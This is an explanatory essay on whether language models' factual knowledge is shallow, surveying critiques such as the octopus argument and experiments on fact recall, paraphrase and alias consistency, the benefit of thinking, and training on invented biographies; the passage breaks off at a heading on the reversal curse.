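# Is language models' factual knowledge skin deep? The evidence on how facts are stored and retrieved

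## What the critique claims and how a language model works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program predicts a very large body of text well. The finished model can then give Paris as the capital of France without searching the web or opening a document. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can supply from its weights alone. Most of this literature treats a fact as a statement that links a subject to an object by a relation, such as (France, capital-of, Paris).

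A language model can answer one question about a fact correctly and still fail another about the same fact. Suppose a user asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the model correctly names the Boardwalk club. When the user then asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model gets it wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oasis fact to illustrate a common failure of recall, which means producing a stored fact in answer to a question. In the paper's tests of 13 models, reversing the question lowered recall in 12, while rephrasing it alone made no significant difference.

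Critics take errors like this as a sign that the knowledge was only skin deep, but different critics use the phrase for different complaints.

### What the critics argue

The most general complaint, made by Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*, is about meaning. They distinguish the form of language (marks on a page, bytes, sounds) from its meaning, which they define as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that people use $e$ to evoke. The intent is about something outside language, and training text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn the pairing, however much text it gets.

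Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and one day cuts the line and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't send anything useful because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it the bear question.

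That reply has dated, but the argument was never mainly about GPT-2. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would let the octopus go on giving good answers forever, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world, and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This assumes that a system must either grasp meaning or memorise pairs, which is much of what the dispute is about. They also limit the claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They grant that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from the unit tests in a collection of computer code, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Developers of today's chatbots also train them on human ratings, checked answers and often images, so the strict argument covers only the first stage of their training.

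In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru (2021) describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning" ("stochastic" means random in the statistical sense). They argue that the output seems coherent because readers habitually form a picture of the writer and interpret the words in its light, even when nobody wrote them. One of their examples is a biography of a Russian mercenary leader, full of dates and postings, generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. On their account, a reader who finds the biography informative is imagining an author who meant to inform.

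In *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun concede more. They allow that predicting text well brings "some genuine understanding", but a shallow kind, like that of a student who has picked up a professor's jargon. Like the present critique, they use the phrase "skin-deep", which they apply to a model's common sense. They think the knowledge models lack is mostly non-linguistic, such as images, maps and practical know-how. Some of their examples are out of date. They describe a model that can explain long division but not do it, and whose memory covers roughly a paragraph, but current models can divide and accept inputs as long as books. Their central point still holds, though it bears less on facts than one might expect. They say that language excels at expressing discrete objects, their properties and the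 relations between them, which includes facts such as (France, capital-of, Paris).

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a related suspicion, that models can produce expert work without the understanding people usually need to produce it. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways. The first compared writing a good answer with picking the correct answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing and worse at picking; on 7 datasets, both models did. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were far off the topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The second test asked a model about its own output. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

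Both models are now several generations old. West and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Most of the tasks concern text in the model's context, and the pattern can reverse for facts recalled from the weights. The models Calderon and colleagues tested could often pick out an answer they failed to produce.

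### Weights as a knowledge base

A year before the octopus thought experiment, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed nearly the opposite picture in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. A knowledge base is a database of facts that a program can query with a pattern such as (Dante, born-in, X). Building one from text takes several specialised programs run in sequence, and errors accumulate at each step. Petroni and colleagues suggested instead asking a language model to fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly.

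They tried this on 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, with one hand-written sentence pattern per relation. The strongest model was BERT-large, a 340-million-weight Google model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. It ranked the right word first, out of about 21,000 candidates, for 32.3% of the facts. A conventional system, given the relevant Wikipedia sentences and generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%.

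These averages somewhat overstate the model's knowledge, because a rule that always picks the most common objects for each relation scores 22% without using any information about the subject. The result is more impressive for one-to-one relations such as capital-of, where BERT-large scored 74.5%, the conventional system 10%, and the frequency rule under 2%.

Petroni and colleagues called their figures a lower bound because a model sometimes produced a fact with another sentence pattern after missing it with the chosen one. A critic can cite the same observation as evidence that the knowledge depends on the pattern. Petroni and colleagues also cautioned that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. Bender and Koller quote the 2019 paper's phrase "recall factual knowledge" as a gross overclaim if it means recall in the human sense. They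 add that researchers should define the words if they are technical terms.

Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, takes a position in between. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says models form partial hypotheses about how some parts of the world work but also use shallower statistical shortcuts. The article also reports an experiment that fits this view, in which Keyon Vafa and coworkers trained a model on taxi journeys in New York. The model produced usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. A user who asked only for ordinary journeys would have had little reason to suspect these errors.

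### Four claims that experiments can test

"Skin deep" is too loose to test as it stands. At least four narrower claims sit inside it, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Models answer factual questions unreliably, mixing correct answers with equally fluent false ones.
- What a model can answer depends on the wording or direction of the question, so it has learned word sequences more than facts.
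- Nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds a given fact.
- Nobody can tell, by examining a model's internal state, whether an answer is true or whether the model treats it as true.

The claims about reliability and wording come fairly directly from the critics. The other two come from taking the knowledge-base comparison literally. A database administrator can find the row for France, read it and correct it. If a model's weights are a knowledge base, it seems fair to expect that someone could do something similar with them.

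No result on these four claims will settle the wider dispute about meaning and reference. If an octopus answered "Paris" however the question was worded, and a biologist found the cell responsible and could predict from it when the octopus would be wrong, all four claims would be false of that octopus. Bender and Koller could still say that it had never connected the word "Paris" with a city, and they would be right by their definition of meaning. Failing the tests wouldn't show a lack of meaning either, because people also have moments when they can't recall a name they know, and nobody infers that they never grasped what it refers to.

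### From a prompt to an answer

Readers need some picture of what is inside a model to understand the claims about location and internal states. Nearly all current language models use variants of one design, the transformer. The short prompt "The capital of France is" is enough to illustrate its parts.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has about five. A rare surname might be split into three or four. A learned table gives each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this stage, the vector for "France" is the same in every sentence, apart from any information added about its position.

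The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in very large ones. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something and adds the result, and the running sum, which every later layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical layer $l$ updates the vector $x_t$ at token position $t$ like this:

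$$a_t = x_t^{(l)} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_t^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_t^{(l+1)} = a_t + \mathrm{MLP}(a_t)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. Each head weights every available position by a learned measure of its relevance to the current one, then adds up their information in proportion to those weights. In models that write from left to right, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "France" can include information from "capital" but not from "is".

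The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward part, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second large matrix to return the vector to its original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. MLPs hold a large share of a model's weights, and some researchers regard MLPs as the model's memory for facts.

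Only the last position, "is", produces the next word. Its initial vector contains nothing about France, so attention heads have to bring that information across at some layer. After the final layer the model multiplies the vector $h$ at "is" by another matrix $W$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{The capital of France is}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

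Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If the only candidates were "Paris", "Lyon" and "London", with scores of 9, 5 and 4, their probabilities would be about 98%, 2% and under 1%. The program picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again. The same process produces what companies call thinking, which is intermediate text the model generates before its final answer. Each token of that text becomes input for the next.

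The weights in all these matrices start out random. During the main stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each next token in the training text, and its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that follows. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss. No one enters facts into a table, and training on "The capital of France is Paris" adjusts many of the same weights as training on a recipe or a football report, so it is an open question whether each fact is stored in its own place.

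The loss depends on what the text says, whether or not it is true, so learning to predict a common error lowers the loss just as learning to predict a common truth does. A sentence that mentions France before Paris trains the model to predict "Paris" from "France", but the model needs other sentences to learn to predict "France" from "Paris". Developers later train the model further to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. This changes how it responds, but it still computes each answer by the steps above.

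### What it can mean for a model to know a fact

Much confusion in this debate comes from using "know" to mean different things. A model has memorised a text if it gives that text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains. Producing "The capital of France is Paris" is poor evidence of memorisation, because any competent model can easily predict that sentence. Reproducing a long passage from an obscure web page word for word is good evidence, but the model may still be unable to answer a question about the passage's content.

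A fact is encoded if the weights contain it in some form, whether or not the model can produce it on request. This is hard to observe directly, so Calderon and colleagues test for it by giving a model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the object of the fact. The model completes the passage eight times and, separately, answers a question placed at the end of it eight times. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct. The test is deliberately easy, and a model that had only memorised the passage would also pass. To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass on all four ordinary questions, two phrasings in each direction. By these definitions, the model in the Oasis example has encoded the fact and can recall it in one direction, but does not know it.

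Philosophers define knowledge differently. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions into conditions on a language model. Under these conditions, a model "believes" a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to its alternatives. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with a plain-language version of each definition.

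| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it, all that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | it belongs to the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
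| Intellectual virtue | it is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably believes it and its relevant consequences, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The same model can count as knowing a fact under one definition of knowledge but not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. Its answers also included the claims that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Under the strict true-belief definition, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does meet the definition based on justification, because it could explain the classification step by step, and the one based on predictive accuracy, because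 "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

When asked directly whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers in the survey said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Most experiments on factual knowledge don't address this question. They use the rule that Petroni and colleagues set in 2019, which counts a correct completion as knowledge without checking what else the model believes. Fierro and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't meet even the true-belief definition of knowledge.

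## Asking the same fact in different ways

The simplest way to test a model's factual knowledge is to ask it questions. This works even on commercial models whose developers publish neither the weights nor the training data. But any single answer has several possible explanations. A model that correctly gives Rome as someone's birthplace may have recalled the fact, or it may have guessed a likely city for a person with an Italian name. If the answer is wrong, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the question may have failed to bring it out. Researchers try to separate these cases by keeping the fact the same and changing something else, such as the wording, the name, the direction of the question, the surrounding text, or whether the model reasons before answering.

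### Early tests with blanks to fill

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built a fill-in-the-blank test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Its main score counts only a model's top choice, which hides many near misses. BERT-large had the right word among its top ten choices for around 60% of the facts and among its top hundred for 80%. It completed "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___" with Rome and ranked the correct answer, Florence, a close second. Florence's high rank could reflect faint knowledge of Conti or a sensible guess about an Italian.

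Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found that BERT-large was often guessing. They built a second set of questions with LAMA's 41 relations, in which every correct answer to a relation was equally common. The model's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its responses, on average, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, as in "___ was born in ___", the model's predictions for more than half of the relations still correlated strongly with its predictions when the subject was included.

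A prompt about the wrong relation could even score higher than a prompt about the right one. On questions about where people worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11% and "x was born in y" scored 40%, because the second prompt encouraged guesses closer to the usual answers. Still, a model that always gave the most common answer would have scored under 2% on the balanced questions, so BERT's 16.5% was not all guesswork.

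Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested what happens when only the wording changes. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, including paraphrases such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They made the task easier than LAMA by letting the model choose only among plausible answers for the relation. BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases 61.1% of the time. It was right for 48.1% of the facts with LAMA's original wording, for 65.7% with at least one wording, and for 29.5% with every wording. The estimate of how many facts BERT knew therefore depends heavily on whether it had to answer correctly with every wording or just one.

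*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists studies that found models inconsistent under negation, between languages, and between singular and plural forms. It also notes the objection that some answers were easy to guess from the names.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) examined how the subject of a question, rather than its wording, affects accuracy. It introduced PopQA, a set of questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Models did worse on less popular subjects, and giving them retrieved text to read helped most on those subjects. PopQA could not test whether models had never stored the rare facts, as the results seemed to suggest, because a model that has stored a fact but cannot recall it also answers wrongly.

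### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They had a language model pick facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, write questions about them, and use web search to check that each question had only one possible answer. If any question about a fact failed a check, they dropped the fact. After a manual review, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

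One of these facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. For the two encoding tasks, the Wikipedia passage stops at the word "bassist". The four ordinary questions come without the passage. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

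A second language model graded the eight responses to each question. If $c_q$ responses are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Vague or evasive responses do not count. For a fact $f$ with encoding tasks $E_f$ and ordinary questions $Q_f$, encoding takes a pass on any one task ($\exists$) and knowing takes a pass on every question ($\forall$):

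$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

When Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has encoded a fact, they always turn the model's thinking off, so that it has less chance to work the answer out. They test whether the model knows the fact both with thinking on and with it off.

These results sort each fact into one of five profiles. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, they work like this:

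- Encoding failure: the model cannot supply "the Boardwalk" even with the passage in front of it, and does not pass the four ordinary questions either.
- Recall failure: the model supplies the club's name when it has the passage, but fails at least one ordinary question even after thinking. It may, for instance, be unable to say which famous band first played there.
- Recall with thinking: the model passes with the passage, and passes all four ordinary questions only if it thinks first.
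- Direct recall: the model passes with the passage and passes all four ordinary questions without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails with the passage, but thinking gets it through all four questions. It might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

A model that can name the club but not the band falls under "recall failure" or "recall with thinking", depending on how it answers when it has time to think. The profiles do not distinguish this model from one that fails all four questions.

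### What the profiles show

The table gives results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts that the graders could classify. It omits inference without encoding, which accounts for 1% or less in each of these models. Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
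| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models, among the strongest available at the time, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. According to the paper's summary, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking (the shares in the table add up to 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5). Calderon and colleagues compare missing facts to empty shelves and unreachable ones to lost keys, and conclude that the strongest models' failures mostly involve unreachable facts.

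In the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled, even with thinking, rose from 13% to about a third. Some of that rise is expected, since a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, but storing more facts did not by itself make them all available.

The results on rare facts change how one should interpret PopQA. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In 10 of the 13 models, the gap in recall was much wider than the gap in encoding. The exceptions were the smaller Gemma models, for which the older explanation,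 that rare facts are missing, still fits.

The pattern is similar for reverse questions, which ask about a fact in the opposite direction from the source text. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts on these questions, compared with 82.9% when the question ran in the same direction as the text. But in the multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the association in both directions but have difficulty producing it in reverse.

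The multiple-choice result supports a weaker conclusion. A multiple-choice question names the candidates, so a model can take each band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which is the easy direction. Success shows that the model can get at the fact somehow, but it could do this without any stored link from the club to the band. Experiments that control the training text can help explain why the order of the names matters.

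### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in all four of four, and this difference alone would produce a gap. Suppose that a model passes each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the passage doesn't help. It will count as having encoded $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and as knowing $0.9^4 = 66\%$. This 33-point gap is about the size of GPT-5's, although no fact is harder for this imaginary model to recall than any other.

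A model that can answer one phrasing will usually answer the other, so real answers are not independent. If the two questions in each pair always succeeded or failed together, the same calculation would give 90% and 81%. The definitions could therefore account for a small part of the gap or for most of it. On ParaRel, BERT scored 65.7% when it had to get at least one wording right and 29.5% when it had to get every wording right. That 36-point difference came entirely from the scoring rule, so the effect can be large in practice.

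The published figures allow a rough correction for GPT-5. It passed the direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts, the reverse questions for 74%, and both pairs for about 65%. It therefore failed in both directions for only about 8% of encoded facts and in just one direction for about 28%, so it could reliably produce most of its "lost" facts in one direction. Knowledge available in only one direction could fairly be called "skin deep", but these results don't support the claim that the model cannot reach a third of what it has stored.

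The direct questions are easier to compare with the encoding tasks because they ask for the same answer in similar words and differ mainly in omitting the passage. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of its encoded facts. That is about half the headline rate and probably a better estimate of how often the model needs the passage to answer correctly, though it is still substantial for facts the model has supposedly stored.

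Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depend on the pass mark of 0.5. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the mark was 0.99, and recall failures became more important under stricter marks. They varied how reliably a model had to answer each question but kept the one-of-two and four-of-four rules the same.

The model may also guess the answer from the passage rather than recall it. The passages are about 100 words long, and even one that omits the answer can contain enough clues to infer it. Cao and colleagues found this with BERT. Adding a relevant paragraph raised its LAMA score from 30.4% to 41.4%, and the score was still 35.7% when they blanked out the answer wherever it appeared. Most of the improvement came from paragraphs in which BERT could work out the missing word from the rest of the text. A strong modern model should be much better at this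 than BERT was.

The way WikiProfile was built reduces this problem. The instructions for choosing facts ruled out, for example, the statement that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa, because anyone can infer the country from the city. Later checks kept only 36% of the candidate facts. The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding task for just 14% of the facts, which also shows that the passages don't make the answer obvious to every model. But none of this measures how often a strong model guesses correctly. Running the same tasks on events that happened after a model's training data ends could measure that, because every success would have to be a guess. Until someone does this, 95 to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of encoding.

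Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing made no significant difference to overall success rates, but two phrasings can have equal rates while succeeding on different facts. ParaRel used a harder test, counting disagreements fact by fact. WikiProfile also uses only two polished phrasings per direction. The result shows that models no longer need Wikipedia's own wording to do well, an important improvement over the BERT era, but it doesn't show that individual answers stay the same when the wording changes.

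### Calling the subject by another name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers fact by fact when only the subject's name changes and the question and correct answer stay the same. The names come from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the page for The New York Times. The resulting dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions, each pair using a page's title and one alternative name. The 13 models tested were mostly openly documented research models, and none were at the frontier.

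Pythia-12B, a research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave it as actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave Cape Town as J. M. Coetzee's birthplace with or without the full stops in his initials. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model gave the wrong sport for a footballer under his full name, José García Castro, but the right one under his nickname, Pepillo II.

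These examples fit the overall pattern, in which changes of spelling, punctuation or accents rarely mattered. Common errors such as misspellings mattered more, and different names and abbreviations mattered most. Initials like NYT were especially difficult. In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs based on PopQA, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of cases. The pairs included many facts it got wrong under both names. When it was right under the page title, it was wrong under the alternative about 40% of the time.

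Whether this makes the knowledge shallow depends on why the second name fails. If the model has not learned that Jack Back is David Guetta, it is missing a different fact, and a person who knows Guetta well might make the same mistake. Some evidence supports this reading. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, it scored 52% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. But its scores for different kinds of names did not correspond to how much trouble those kinds caused, so missing knowledge of aliases is probably not the whole explanation.

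If a model memorised facts separately for each of a person's names, its accuracy with a name should depend on how often that name appears in the training text. If it pooled facts across names, the person's total mentions under any name should matter. Nishida and colleagues counted both in the training text of ten models and found that each had some relation to accuracy. In Pythia-12B, the partial correlation with accuracy was 0.14 for total mentions, holding the name's own frequency constant, and 0.07 for the name's own frequency, holding total mentions constant. These correlations are weak, but they are evidence against the idea that models learn only strings of words, since training on text about someone under one name seems to help with questions that use another.

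### Why thinking helps

Thinking was the most effective way to recover facts in WikiProfile. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of facts that were encoded but not directly known, but at most about 20% of facts that were not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and for GPT-5 it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

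It is odd that thinking helps with questions like these, since the name of the club where a band first played can't be worked out in steps like a maths problem. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking they could switch on and off: two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k throughout and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the gain came from better recall.

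Part of the effect doesn't depend on the content of the thinking. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. Writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, so the length itself mattered, probably because every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. Filler never fully matched real thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified its benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

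The rest of the effect comes from related facts that the model recalls while thinking. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from the thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model named the tenth king when given the first nine, but not when given filler of similar length. Across both question sets, lists of recalled facts recovered most of the improvement from thinking.

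The drawback of recalling facts this way is that the model can invent the intermediate facts it relies on. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking for each question. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers. The gap was considerably smaller, but still present, when they compared samples for the same question. Keeping only samples whose stated facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

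Training in step-by-step thinking also seems to matter. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistent in models trained for it. In Gemma 3, which was not, asking for step-by-step reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was correct but less likely that the answers were consistently correct, as one would expect if the model were just trying more guesses. Even models trained to think do not make full use of thinking for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on trivia and search-engine questions and found that they recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

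## Training models on facts chosen by the experimenter

Anyone testing a finished model has to guess what was in its training text. Suppose a model can name the club where Oasis first played but, given the club, can't name the band that played its first show there. The training text may hardly ever have mentioned the club before the band, or it may have done so often and the model learned little from it. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by inventing facts and training a model on them. They then know which facts the training text contained, how often and in what words, and they can rule out that the model picked up the answer from a similar question on the web.

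### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. They drew the first five attributes at random, so that knowing one didn't help predict another, and the employer determined the sixth. A program then turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 patterns. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

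They trained small GPT-2-style models, most with 124 million weights, from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning showed the models what a question looks like, but they could learn the test answers only from the biographies.

When each person had a single biography, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute over 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

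Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct test answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

One wording of a fact can be enough if the model learns from other data how to store facts of that kind. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead did not help. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training data from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half,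 who had one biography each.

### Where the model encodes an attribute

To find out why the single biographies failed, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. They gave a model a biography and tried to read all six attributes at six points in the text, each just before one of the attributes appeared. With single biographies, probe accuracy for the employer was only about 2%, close to guessing, until the last token before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned to link Meta to the combination of Anya's birthday, birthplace and degree, rather than to her name.

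With five shuffled wordings, the probes could recover nearly all the attributes at the first of the six points, before the model had processed any of them. The accuracy of a second set of probes, which were given only the person's name, closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

Both models recite the biographies equally well, but one ties an attribute to the person and the other ties it to the words that happened to come before. The second model's knowledge is skin deep in this sense. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, but that is less of a worry here because the probe results closely match the question results.

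### Comparing and calculating with stored facts

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could recall nearly every attribute and asked them questions that required one more step, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, or which of two people studied the "luckier" subject according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. They fine-tuned the models on such questions about up to 50,000 people and tested them on other people. One version of the training had the model answer immediately, while the other included examples that stated the relevant facts first ("October" or "Communications; Music").

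| Question, with 50,000 people in training | Guessing | Answering at once | Stating the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two birth months is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two subjects ranks higher? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How far apart do two subjects rank? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first row overstates the models' ability, because the task only requires sorting 12 months into even and odd. Even so, accuracy was just 76% with 10,000 people in training. When ranking subjects, the models barely beat guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples. Some models could state a full birth date but not the year alone, because the training text always put the month and day first and the models had to produce those to reach the year.

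Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in GPT-4 in 2023. When it had to answer at once, it correctly compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 only 52.3% of the time. Current models normally think before they answer and can write down the two dates first, so this limit now matters much less to users. The result still shows that a model can store two facts in its weights without being able to immediately answer a question that combines them.

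### The reversal curse

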